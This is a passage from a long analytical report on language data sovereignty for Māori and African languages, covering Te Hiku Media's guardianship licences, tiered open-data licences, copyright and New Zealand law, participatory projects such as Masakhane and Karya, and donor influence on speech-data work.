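Te Hiku has a separate *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence for each of several tools. Their shared preamble accepts that publicly accessible tools and data are important but points out that most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the means to benefit from them. It argues that simply opening everything would let Māori be "colonised digitally".

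The licences differ in how they treat what users put in.

| Tool | Purpose | Guardian of the user's data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaituhi | Transcribes recordings | Whoever uploaded it |
| Papa Reo API | Lets other software use Te Hiku's speech tools | Whoever submitted it |
| Rongo | Teaches pronunciation | Te Hiku, once a user shares a recording |

Te Hiku Media keeps guardianship of the transcription tool under the first clause of its *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*. "Guardianship" has no fixed meaning in copyright or contract law, so a judge would have to decide whether it amounts to ownership, a trust or a promise about how Te Hiku will behave.

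The licence forbids people to use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets and language-processing models. Without this ban, a competitor could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through the tool and train its own speech recogniser on the transcripts. Many commercial AI services have similar bans. The wording is unclear about whether the ban covers all language-processing models or only Māori ones, which would matter to someone who trained an English model on English interviews transcribed with Kaituhi.

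Kukutai reports that the Papa Reo licence prohibits surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora, mining Māori data and anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. The last prohibition is so broad that a developer might not know they had breached it until Te Hiku told them. Applicants have to sign a binding agreement before they get access.

The clauses on users' data are more generous. A family that uploads an interview with a grandmother to Kaituhi remains the interview's guardian and decides who else in its workspace may see it. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who submit data can choose whether to let the station use it to improve its services.

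When learners share recordings through the Rongo app, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of those recordings and of the learners' scores and progress. Te Hiku avoided the big platforms because they demanded rights over uploads. Its own terms look a little similar, but Rongo processes speech on the phone and collects nothing unless the learner chooses to share it. Te Hiku also limits its use of the data to purposes that fit Māori values and the revival of the language, such as improving its models.

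Te Hiku calls the licence a work in progress and reserves the right to change it. That right helps a guardian respond to unforeseen technology, but it is a risk for a company whose product depends on the tools. Te Hiku also holds copyright in the text of the licence, so other communities need its permission to use that text.

*Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (Taiuru, 2021) adapts the licence into six versions, for Māori generally, tribes, subtribes, meeting places, organisations and families. Anyone may use the data and pass it on free of charge with the licence attached, but nobody may sell it or use it commercially. This is simpler than asking Te Hiku for access, but it also stops a Māori business from using the data in a language course it sells. Taiuru's definition of Māori data is far too broad for any licence to govern, because it includes anything that describes Māori people's environments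 or may affect them, which could cover New Zealand's weather records.

### Different terms for different users

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence takes a different approach to the imbalance that worries Te Hiku. Lawyers at universities in South Africa and Kenya developed it for African datasets, and its Igbo name means roughly "build up the community". People in Africa and other developing countries can use and adapt the data on generous conditions, while users in richer countries must also give the source community something in return, in money or another form.

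This approach suits Yorùbá better than Indigenous data sovereignty does, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the Yorùbá are an Indigenous people. It lets a developer in Lagos build a product without negotiating, but requires a company in California to give something back.

The Esethu framework, which researchers led by the South African company Lelapa AI published in 2025, applies a similar idea to a corpus of speech in isiXhosa, a South African language. Its licence favours African developers and charges outside companies for commercial use. The income is meant to pay for more data, so that the corpus keeps growing after a grant runs out. This will work only if companies are willing to pay for the corpus.

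Tiered licences create some hard cases. Many Nigerian start-ups register in the American state of Delaware because investors prefer it, so a rule based on where an organisation is registered would charge them. A rule based on where people work might give the local terms to staff at Google's AI laboratory in Accra. A rule based on ownership would handle both kinds of company better, but someone would have to check who the owners are. A Yorùbá graduate student working at a university in Texas would be another hard case.

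Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has moved towards letting communities choose how their data is shared. Its Common Voice project asks volunteers to record sentences and gives the recordings away without conditions. In 2025 it also launched the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where dataset owners choose the licence and can restrict who downloads the data. Users need an account and must accept the terms, so the owners have a record of who agreed to what.

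### What a licence can enforce

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Te Hiku can sue a developer who signs its agreement and then breaks it. The operator of a crawler that copies an interview from a public web page has signed no agreement, and the crawler may never load the page with the terms. In 2024 a Californian court ruled against Meta in its case against the data company Bright Data, because Meta's terms did not prohibit collecting public data while logged out. Requiring a login therefore protects a corpus better than posting a notice at the bottom of a website.

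Contracts are also weak against leaks. If a community licenses its recordings to *n* organisations, and each has an independent chance *p* of letting a copy escape, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 50 licensees independently has a 2% chance of leaking the recordings, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The community could sue the licensee that leaked them, but a stranger who found them online would never have agreed to the licence.

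Copyright also binds people who have no contract with the owner, which is why open-source licences work. In 2008 an American appeals court ruled that Robert Jacobsen, who wrote free software for model railways, could sue for copyright infringement when a company ignored his licence's conditions. The ruling would help a community that owned the copyright in its recordings. But a licence that relies on copyright alone doesn't apply where the law already allows a use without permission, as Creative Commons, the organisation behind the most widely used open licences, states of its own. Japan allows much copying for data analysis, and in 2025 two federal judges in California accepted that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them.

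Copyright also expires. In New Zealand it generally lasts 50 years for a sound recording, though the government has agreed to extend this to 70. Under the current rule, an interview with an elder that a station recorded and broadcast in 1995 would lose this protection at the end of 2045, when her grandchildren may still care who uses it. Her words may have a separate copyright that lasts longer, but it would belong to her heirs rather than her tribe.

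Some communities use labels where they have no enforceable rights. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have attached Traditional Knowledge labels to wax cylinder recordings of their ancestors, made in 1890 and held in the Library of Congress. The community uses the labels to tell visitors how it wants the recordings treated. Kukutai points out that the labels have no legal force, but they help librarians and researchers who want to respect those wishes. A crawler would not detect them unless its operator programmed it to check for them.

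No court appears to have ruled on the Kaitiakitanga, Nwulite Obodo or Esethu licences. Two older Australian cases suggest what judges might do. In 1976 members of the Pitjantjatjara people stopped an anthropologist's book from being sold in the Northern Territory because it contained ceremonial secrets that they had told him in confidence. In 1998 a judge rejected the Ganalbingu people's claim to share the copyright in a painting by one of their artists, John Bulun Bulun, but ruled that the artist had a duty to protect it on their behalf. A radio station that owns the copyright in an elder's interview might owe her tribe a similar duty. Neither case would help a community protect ordinary conversation that anyone can hear on the radio.

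Technical barriers can protect data that the law does not. Āhau, a Māori company, makes an app in which families record their genealogy. The app keeps the information encrypted on users' devices or on a computer belonging to their kinship group, so the company has no central database for anyone to copy or demand. This approach suits a family tree much better than a dictionary, which is useful only if many people can read it.

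Another barrier Carroll and colleagues mention is keeping records in an Indigenous language or dialect that outsiders cannot read. Better machine translation will make this less effective. A community that welcomes a translation tool for its schools may also make its private records easier for outsiders to read.

### New Zealand law

New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy, as Kukutai observed in 2024. An amendment in force since May 2026 requires organisations to tell people when they collect personal information about them from someone else, but it also protects individuals rather than groups.

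Māori claimants asked for stronger protection in the Wai 262 case in 1991. Twenty years later, the Waitangi Tribunal recommended a commission to hear objections to the use of Māori cultural works and knowledge, but no government has created one. The University of Waikato's *TKRI IP Guidelines* (2024) notes that the mismatch between intellectual property law and Indigenous cultural rights still limits how much control guardians have.

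Parliament has legislated in one case, the haka *Ka Mate*, which New Zealand's rugby team performs before matches. A 2014 law requires certain commercial users to credit the haka's composer, the Ngāti Toa chief Te Rauparaha, but gives the tribe neither payment nor a veto. A similar law for speech data would require OpenAI to name its sources, which would answer Papa Reo's first question but not the other two.

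New Zealand's courts may do more than its parliament to protect Māori data. In 2022 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ellis v R* that tikanga, or Māori custom, is part of the country's common law. A judge interpreting Te Hiku's licence could therefore consider a guardian's duties under tikanga. The ruling does not apply to a company that trains its models in California and has signed nothing in New Zealand.

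### A synthetic voice for Waikato-Maniapoto

IEEE Spectrum's *Māori text-to-speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) reports that Keegan and his master's student Kingsley Eng have built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori and are trying to place it under tribal control. For the voice, Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, read aloud from books for 4.5 hours, then recorded sentences and rare words chosen by Keegan's brother Peter, a specialist in Māori linguistics. After cleaning the recordings, the team had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech.

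Eng got far better results when he converted the text into symbols for sounds than when he gave the model plain letters. Vowel length matters in Māori, where *keke* means "cake", *kēkē* "armpit" and *kekē* "to creak". He adapted a set of Māori pronunciation rules from eSpeak NG, an open-source program. He then compared three open-source systems and chose Piper, which performed best and can run offline on a local machine.

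The voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. For a synthetic voice, this measures how much of its speech someone or something else transcribes wrongly. Some of the errors may therefore be the transcriber's fault, and clear speech can still sound artificial. The team also asked 68 fluent speakers to say which recordings were human and which were synthetic, and they were right 65% of the time. If listeners truly recognise a share *d* of the recordings and guess the rest, then:

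share correct = d + (1 − d) / 2

A score of 65% gives *d* = 0.30, so on this simple model people could tell the difference in about three cases out of ten. Such a low rate is impressive for so little data, especially as some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives.

Google paid for much of the work. According to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), Keegan received an unexpected email offering money for "Protocols for responsible Māori language technologies". The university describes the gift as substantial but has not disclosed the amount. The money came without restrictions, and Google claimed no share in the result. Keegan used it to hire Eng and Māori language experts and to pay Katipa fairly.

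An unrestricted gift is much better for the recipient than Lionbridge's offer to buy recordings. But a community can't count on unsolicited emails offering such gifts, and Keegan says Māori can't rely on a large international company to save their language. The voice also needs hosting and computing power. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, has donated both for one year, after which someone will have to pay for them.

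Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law, but from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, because she inherited it from her ancestors and has to protect it for her grandchildren. The team has not released the model publicly. As of May 2026, Keegan was discussing guardianship with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. They will have to agree on questions such as whether a Raukawa school needs the other two tribes' approval to use the model, and what happens if Katipa wants her voice withdrawn.

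Google still runs its maps, but it has tried a more limited form of guardianship for the Māori place names in them. Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* names the Māori Language Commission as the first guardian of the word list, with a group of custodians to follow.

Keegan eventually wants each tribe to have its own large language model. A synthetic voice can be built from hours of recorded speech, but a language model needs far more text than any one tribe has written. A Maniapoto model would probably have to start from a general model that someone else trained on web text, including Māori text taken without permission. The tribe could control the finished model even though it had not controlled all the training data.

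### UNESCO and data commons

UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, is promoting a broader arrangement called a data commons, in which a community collectively decides who may use its data and on what terms. This usually includes a licence, but the community also needs people to make decisions, somewhere to store the data and a way to share any income.

In June 2026 UNESCO, Microsoft and the GovLab, a research centre at New York University, announced a programme to help Indigenous teams plan such commons. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* says an earlier competition drew more than 175 proposals from around the world, many of them about Indigenous languages. Five or six teams will receive six months of training and advice, then present their plans to possible funders. Because the programme does not create any commons,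 its success will depend on whether those funders pay for them.

The organisers say applications must be Indigenous-led. The application form, *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, also allows people who are not Indigenous to apply if they have a continuing relationship with a community and a letter of support from it. The form includes a promise that the partners will not collect, store or use data about Indigenous communities. This safeguard is useful because one of the partners, Microsoft, sells AI models and would benefit from better language data.

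The three organisations met Indigenous leaders, researchers and companies in New York in September, and UNESCO published the conclusions on 21 October. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the conclusions call for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of a system's design. They are not binding, so a community that built a commons on this advice would still need contracts, copyright or passwords to keep out a company that ignored its terms.

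### Who pays for restriction

A restrictive licence mainly limits developers who check its terms. OpenAI trained Whisper on Māori recordings without asking Te Hiku, while a small company in Whangārei that wants to make Māori subtitles for deaf children has to apply and wait. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) says its small team cannot respond to every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters. This priority is sensible, but a local developer who follows the licence can end up with less Māori data than a foreign company that never asked.

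Restrictions on use can also protect the guardian from competition. Te Hiku develops speech tools and decides who may use them to build Māori datasets, so a rival Māori developer who wants to do so has to ask a competitor for permission. Taiuru writes that no single group represents Māori, since each tribe is autonomous and most hold no elections for representatives. Carroll and colleagues would reply that a people does not lose its authority because its institutions are imperfect, and that states with far worse institutions control their citizens' data. Published criteria, a deadline for answering requests and an appeal to someone outside the organisation would reduce the risk that a guardian uses its control to block competitors. Sill's reviewable procedures are a similar safeguard.

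Open-source advocates object on principle to licences that ban surveillance or favour Africans, because the standard definition of open source forbids discrimination against fields of use and against people or groups. A licence that favours Africans doesn't meet this definition even if its name includes the word "open". Tiered licences can also make data hard to combine. Wikipedia's licence does not let people add further restrictions when they share adapted text, so a developer who merged Yorùbá Wikipedia with a corpus under a tiered licence might be unable to publish the result legally.

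Community projects also benefit from software that others have released openly. The Waikato voice depends on Piper and eSpeak NG, and Te Hiku built its first recogniser with Mozilla's open software. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Mahelona, of Te Hiku, tells communities to embrace open software and hardware while keeping their data off "free" platforms such as YouTube. Treating data differently from software is reasonable because recordings of elders who have died cannot be remade the way a tool can. The distinction applies less well to Te Hiku's own models and software, which the licences also restrict.

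Restricting access to data has not left Māori with poor language tools. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, describe an update to Te Hiku's speech recogniser that reduced its overall errors but failed on a local accent. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce *whakarongo* ("listen") as *hakarongo*. The updated model began to spell such words as they were pronounced, so *whakamua* ("forward") came out as the meaningless *haka mua*. Staff suspected that 930 hours of added English had made it link the sound too strongly with the letter *h*. A company that looked only at the overall error rate would probably have released the update, but Te Hiku held it back until staff had fixed the problem, partly by adding about 90 hours of Māori speech from around the country.

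Te Hiku is an unusual case, though. It had an archive going back to 1990 and, by Mahelona's account, $15 million in funding. Māori speakers can also use chatbots and speech recognisers from companies that ignored the station's wishes, so their experience doesn't show what happens when a restriction holds. A language with 3,000 speakers, one restricted archive and no engineers could easily end up with no tools.

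### Open release as sovereignty

Some African developers describe open release as a form of sovereignty. *Pearl-Chat* (Kambale and Sankara, 2026) presents a small language model for Luganda, which more than 10 million people speak in Uganda. In discussing linguistic sovereignty, Kambale and Sankara argue that dependence on foreign commercial models threatens African languages. They published the model under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it, so that it remains "accessible, editable, and preserved".

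A first attempt can require little computing power. Pearl-Chat has 8.5 million parameters and took under four minutes to train. The team made its own token list for Luganda, which split a sample sentence into 16 tokens, compared with 32 for GPT-4o's. Because companies usually charge by the token, a Luganda speaker can pay more than an English speaker for the same message, and a better token list would reduce that difference.

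The model itself is much less convincing. Nearly half of its training text comes from the Bible, and its final test had only six prompts. It reproduced five of the expected answers exactly, including a long one describing it as a computer program that helps people in Luganda. A model this small is unlikely to produce that answer word for word unless it had seen something very similar in training. The team removed only exact duplicates, so near-copies could have remained. Pearl-Chat shows that Ugandans can build and share their own model, but not that it can replace a commercial one.

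Kambale and Sankara are mainly worried about dependence, which open release helps with because no company can later withdraw the model or raise its price. But open release also makes appropriation easier, which is Te Hiku's main concern. A foreign company could build Pearl-Chat into a paid product and owe its makers little more than a copyright notice.

The two approaches suit different kinds of data. Pearl-Chat was trained on datasets that were already on Hugging Face, so a restrictive licence on the model would have kept very little from large companies and made the model harder for students in Kampala to use. Te Hiku's recordings of elders born before 1930 are irreplaceable, and no company has a copy unless the station broadcast them or put them online. A community with both kinds of material could publish a spelling checker and a list of common words, license its everyday recordings on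 tiered terms, and let families control their own histories.

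## Participation, ownership and the sharing of benefits

A licence governs who may use a corpus, but it applies only after somebody has chosen the language, the topics and the people to record. Many projects now involve speakers earlier and call this participation, though how much power those speakers have varies widely between projects.

### Four things people call participation

People use the word "participation" for several different arrangements. For example, a university that wants to build a speech recogniser for farmers near Ibadan could ask some Yorùbá farmers what they think of the plan, or pay them to record sentences. It could let them decide what the software should do, and they might prefer something that reads land documents aloud. Or it could give their cooperative ownership of the recordings and the finished software.

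When a university builds a language corpus from farmers' recordings, asking the farmers' opinion does not answer any part of the colonial critique, because the university can ignore what they say. Paying them to record, with their informed consent, answers the complaint that collectors take material without permission. If the farmers' cooperative owns the corpus, it can also set a price or refuse a buyer, which addresses the concerns about value and control. But farmers could own a corpus whose topics and categories outsiders chose, which would leave the old ranking of whose knowledge counts in place. Only ownership combined with a say in the research question answers the whole critique.

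The usual ways of grading participation leave out ownership. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane and colleagues, 2020) divides participation into work, consultation and justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) explains that work includes having your data used for training without consent or pay, and that a one-off focus group is consultation. Justice requires a lasting relationship in which a community helps to decide whether and how to build a model. A community could have such a relationship without any legal right to the model.

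### Masakhane

Masakhane, a network of African researchers, began amid a shortage of specialists. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2018 count in which only five of 2,695 affiliations at the field's five main conferences were African. Building a translation system requires people to write, translate and select text, to train the model, and to judge the results. For most African languages, some of these people were missing or had no contact with the others.

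Masakhane let anyone join, with or without a degree or other qualification, and move between roles. Someone who joined to translate school materials could follow a tutorial and train a model herself, using free computing time from Google. Members met online every week and voted on the agenda.

Within about a year, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined Masakhane. Thirty-three of them contributed 46 translation benchmarks, mostly for translating English into 39 African languages, and they chose the languages themselves. Sixteen of the target languages were in the lowest of the six classes that Joshi's team defined. More than ten participants later published workshop papers about their own languages. The author list of the 2020 paper begins with ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", which represents the whole community.

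Speakers also found problems that the automatic scores had not revealed. Most of the models were trained on Jehovah's Witnesses' texts and scored well on other texts from that source. Eleven volunteers then corrected 707 translations, many of them from a COVID-19 survey. On BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, the Igbo model scored 34.9 on the religious text but 11.9 on the survey, and the Nigerian Pidgin model's score fell from 23.3 to 3.0. These falls are striking because each survey translation was compared with a corrected version of itself, which normally gives a higher score. The Yorùbá model's score rose from 38.6 to 85.9, but only one person checked its translations and may have been lenient.

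Masakhane now has far more money. Its funded arm, the Masakhane African Languages Hub, aims to reach a billion Africans by 2029 with tools in more than 50 languages. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months. Google's charitable arm has given $3 million, according to Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally*. British and Canadian government bodies also support the hub's call for datasets in 50 languages, described in HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026).

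In 2026 the hub also began offering grants of $50,000 to $250,000 through LINGUA Africa, which it launched with Microsoft, Google.org and the Gates Foundation. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 64 countries, with 85% of the applications coming from Africa. About 3% succeeded. Five of the 26 winners listed in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* are based outside Africa, three of them in the United States.

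### What contributors got from three other projects

African Next Voices has recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* puts the Gates Foundation's grant at $2.2 million, and Meta also contributed. African universities and organisations ran the work. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan part, in which 4,677 people recorded 3,005 hours in five languages.

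Speakers in Kenya received $16 for each hour of accepted speech. An accepted hour required 800 to 1,000 sentences, and people in pilot trials read about 350 an hour, so a reader earned roughly $6 or $7 per hour of recording. The average speaker contributed less than 40 minutes of accepted speech, worth about $10, and all the speakers together received about $48,000. Much of the remaining money presumably went to transcribers, reviewers and coordinators, who were also mostly African.

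The Kenyan and South African recordings are under an open licence, so the speakers have little more control over them than Meta does. Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) describe the South African part in *Swivuriso*. They say they chose this licence for openness, but they also criticise such licences for neglecting local control. Marivate knew the alternatives well because he co-founded Lelapa AI, which led the work on the Esethu licence.

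BigScience, an international research project started by Hugging Face and two French computing organisations, asked volunteers to find text rather than record speech. *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Language Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) describes six online hackathons in late 2021, one of them held with Masakhane. Before anyone collected the text, 41 unpaid volunteers listed 192 possible sources and recorded who held each one and on what terms, which made it possible to ask the holders for permission.

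The BigScience hackathons were less representative than the organisers had hoped. Only six entries included Yorùbá. Only two entries named a community as the data holder, while 45 named a university or research institution and 41 named a company. Of the eleven volunteers who answered a survey, three had added sources for nearly all the project's languages, most of which they didn't know. The sources contained too little text to train a large model, so BigScience added OSCAR, a corpus filtered from Common Crawl.

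Karya, a nonprofit in Bengaluru, treats language data mainly as a source of income for poor Indians. TIME reported in 2023 that it paid workers at least $5 an hour, almost 20 times the Indian minimum wage. A teacher named Chandrika earned about $31 for reading Kannada aloud for six hours, about as much as she had left from a month's school pay after bus fares. Karya also turned down four offers of content moderation work that would have exposed workers to traumatic material. The rate was still $5 in 2026, according to NDTV's *Why Manu Chopra's AI Startup Karya Pays Rs 450 An Hour*.

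Karya also promised workers all the revenue whenever it resold a dataset they had helped to make, divided according to their hours. If a resale brings in *R*, someone who worked *h* of the *H* hours receives:

royalty = R × h / H

If 1,000 people worked equal hours on a dataset, a $100,000 resale would bring each of them $100. Split equally among the 48,000 people who worked on Vaani, Karya's collection of Indian dialects, the same amount would come to about $2 each. Vaani is also free for anyone to use. Free access helps developers with little money, but it can make royalties worthless because few companies have a reason to buy the data.

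Karya still advertises royalties, but its impact figures for July 2026 list only wages. By then, Karya had paid $4.42 million and registered more than 200,000 workers, an average of at most about $22 each. Many of them may have done little work, while one woman in Andhra Pradesh had earned $2,762. Karya also reports that workers' annual incomes rose by an average of 25.8%, which is hard to interpret because 72% of them previously had no income of their own.

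| Project | Output | Money to contributors | Rights in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masakhane (2020) | 46 translation benchmarks | None | Authorship, with open access for all |
| African Next Voices (Kenya) | 3,005 hours of speech | About $48,000 to speakers | Much the same as the public's |
| BigScience catalogue | 192 described sources | None | A record of whom to ask |
| Karya | Datasets in over 115 languages | $4.42 million in wages | Royalties promised on resale |

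Karya comes closest to offering ownership, but it promises rights to individual workers rather than to Kannada speakers collectively. The 2020 Masakhane project gave participants the most say over the research question. No project in the table gave a language community the power to stop outsiders from using the result.

### Working with small communities

For *It's how you do things that matters*, Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson interviewed 17 researchers, 12 non-Indigenous and 5 Aboriginal, who had worked in or with Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander communities on language technology. All said that projects should begin with something the community needs, and that finding out what it needs takes a long relationship. Most said the communities they worked with mainly wanted to pass on their culture through language.

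The interviewees disagreed about what researchers should leave behind. Several wanted to build a tool with one community and then give other communities a template to adapt. Other interviewees thought that learning to build the technology could benefit a community more than the finished product. Several warned that apps soon stop working and recommended keeping the recordings in a lasting archive format.

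Cooper's team recommend working through representative bodies, agreeing early on who will control the results, and recognising Indigenous ownership or co-ownership of the data. They also want conferences to judge how researchers worked with a community as well as how accurate their model is. These recommendations would give communities more power than African Next Voices gave its speakers.

The interviews are better evidence of what experienced researchers believe than of what Aboriginal people want. No interviewee came from a Torres Strait Islander community, and the team first approached researchers it already knew of. All three authors did the work at Google, which may matter for their suggestion that researchers demonstrate existing technology at community events. Demonstrations let people ask for tools they hadn't heard of, but a demonstration by Google is likely to lead them to ask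 for what Google already makes.

*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026) reviews government and company projects for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut. It finds both ethical failures and good practice, and concludes that projects need real community control and strict respect for Indigenous data sovereignty. This conclusion is easier to apply to Inuktitut than to Guaraní. Most people in Paraguay speak Guaraní, and most of its speakers there do not consider themselves Indigenous, so a project's organisers would first have to decide which community should have control.

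Chair (2026), in *Linguistic Diversity*, describes young people who want to digitise their language to feel closer to their family, and elders who say "absolutely not". Chair, who leads the Masakhane hub, says that projects should record and accept refusals, but admits she does not know who ultimately owns a language. Collectors may need a chief's or headman's approval to work in a village, but local norms may keep women there from taking part, so a project can have the community's official consent without hearing from women.

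### Free labour and legitimacy

Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company involves people without giving them real power. For example, a company might invite 50 Yorùbá speakers to a workshop, use their corrections and publish their photographs, but keep the model and make all later decisions itself. The company would get free expert labour and a good answer to critics. Abeba Birhane and colleagues argue in *Power to the People?* (2022) that companies can co-opt participation and that its value depends on who mainly benefits. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) adds that some forms of inclusion turn people into data points and give them little in return.

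Masakhane's early volunteers are a partial exception, because they chose the work and wanted the results for themselves. It would be odd to describe a Namibian who organises sessions to record Damara songs and prayers as exploited by a company. But even when volunteers fully control a project, Google can save money by using the models and benchmarks they publish openly without paying them.

The careers of Masakhane's participants are better evidence that control can shift, because people who began by contributing to translation models now decide which languages to record. Kathleen Siminyu, a co-author of the 2020 paper, now chairs the board of the foundation behind the hub. Marivate leads the South African part of African Next Voices. Chris Emezue, another co-author, went on to lead work on a corpus of 1,800 hours of Igbo, Hausa and Yorùbá speech.

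So far, though, control has moved mainly to African researchers. In the Kenyan project, 64% of contributors had been to college or university, and 2.6% had only primary schooling. The project's app often failed on old, cheap phones, and many people were uneasy about giving their ID and phone numbers. Farmers like the one near Ibadan are still much more likely to be a project's intended users than to run it.

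Sloane's team still support involving people, but they want developers to recognise participation as work, adapt consultation to each place, and make long-term commitments where they claim to seek justice. They also propose a shared database of failed projects, which would be useful because researchers have little reason to publish failures such as a community withdrawing from a project.

### Whether donors shape the work

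Chair advises people to "follow the money" to understand the sudden interest in African languages. She says that five years ago technology companies cared about markets where they could make gains, and people laughed when Africans argued for AI in their own languages. Now companies see new customers, and she worries that they will push aside the people who did the early work. Her own hub depends on Google, Microsoft and the Gates Foundation, so she can see the problem unusually well but also has reason to be careful about how she describes it.

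Funders have influenced language research before without dictating results. Held and colleagues describe how DARPA, the American military's research agency, encouraged its grantees around 1990 to attend events where teams competed on the same test. These events helped make benchmark scores the field's main goal. Research on languages of the Soviet Union also surged between 1960 and 1980, as did research on Middle Eastern languages after 2000, but the number of researchers from those regions did not rise to match.

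Unrestricted money, like Google's gift for the Waikato voice, removes the donor's most direct form of influence. But the donor still chooses the recipient, and a group campaigning against Google's use of Māori recordings would be unlikely to receive such an offer. Recipients who hope for another gift may also avoid work that would annoy the donor. This influence is hard to detect because its main effect is that some projects are never proposed.

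The Kenyan corpus shows how hard it is to identify a donor's influence. According to its published figures, it contains roughly 1,105 hours on farming and food but only 119 hours of spontaneous stories. The Gates Foundation, a major funder of African agriculture, paid for the corpus. But Wanzare's team say the emphasis reflects how useful farming tools are in Kenya, where many people farm, and do not attribute it to the foundation. A Kenyan government grant might well have produced the same balance.

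The donors' role in LINGUA Africa is clearer, because Microsoft thanks the Gates Foundation and Google.org for helping to evaluate and select projects. Half of the 26 winning titles mention health, medicine or farming. If the hub published the topics of all 800 applications, outsiders could see whether the selection favoured these subjects, but not whether applicants had chosen topics they expected the donors to like.

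Aiming to reach a billion people also favours large languages. The hub's 50 languages are a small fraction of Africa's, and a project that measures success by its number of users will usually choose Hausa over a village language. LINGUA Africa has made some exceptions, including work on Tjwao, a Zimbabwean language with very few speakers left.

Grants of computing power may create more dependence than grants of cash. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) mentions up to $400,000 in credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, more than the largest cash grant. Some winners can receive credits without cash, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants*. A team that builds its software around these services may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out.

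Marivate's laboratory has received gifts from NVIDIA, Google.org and OpenAI, but his team had to stop training its models early because it did not have enough computing power. OpenAI or Meta could train on the same open recordings for as long as they liked.

Turning the money down would have drawbacks too, since it would probably mean fewer recordings and fewer paid jobs for African researchers. Chair wants African companies and governments to contribute more. Ògúnrẹ̀mí and colleagues point out that even Mozilla, which has supported African speech projects, gets much of its income from a search contract with Google. Karya's dependence is more immediate, because grants paid all 24 of its full-time staff in 2023. Losing its donors could have closed it even if its datasets sold well.

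### Whether speakers' data makes better software

Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research told TIME that less than 1% of the data she receives from Karya typically contains errors, far less than usual. She gave Karya's high wages as a reason. Her experience is relevant, but she is also an unpaid member of Karya's oversight board.

Ògúnrẹ̀mí and colleagues cite AfriBERTa, a language model for African languages trained on less than a gigabyte of text. It performed about as well as XLM-R, a much larger model that covers 100 languages. This is good evidence that a small, carefully chosen corpus can compete with a huge one. It is weaker evidence about participation, because much of AfriBERTa's text came from the BBC's news websites rather than from contributors who had agreed to supply it.

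Marivate and colleagues compared their corpus with an older South African one called NCHLT, and trained a version of Whisper on each. These are the word error rates:

| Training data | Tested on the new corpus | Tested on NCHLT |
|---|---|---|
| New corpus | 24% | 29% |
| NCHLT | 71% | 14% |

The model trained on the new corpus performed much better on unfamiliar recordings than the one trained on NCHLT. Marivate's team attribute this to the wider range of speech in their data, which includes people talking freely, while NCHLT consists of sentences read aloud. But both models were trained on the same number of clips, and the new clips average about 22 seconds, compared with under five in NCHLT. The model trained on the new corpus was therefore probably trained on nearly five times as much speech, and the NCHLT model on few long recordings. Researchers recorded both corpora, so neither represents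 scraped data.

In the new corpus, native speakers wrote the questions that prompted people to talk freely, while the sentences for reading aloud came from existing publications, including Wikipedia. The best-documented model got 15.8% of words wrong in the free speech and 18.2% in the read speech, although read speech is normally easier to transcribe. One reason was bad source text. Some supposedly Zulu sentences were in English and speakers translated them aloud, so the model's correct Zulu transcriptions were counted as errors. Existing text did not cause problems in every language, since the error rate for Venda was 15.2% in free speech and only 6.7% in read speech.

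Whisper improved most in languages it had barely learned from the web. The extra training cut its error rate from 223% to 13% for Setswana and from 190% to 12% for Xitsonga. The training and test recordings came from the same project, so the software would probably do worse in a noisy clinic. But for these two languages, developers had little choice but to use speech that people had agreed to record, because scraped speech had produced almost nothing usable.
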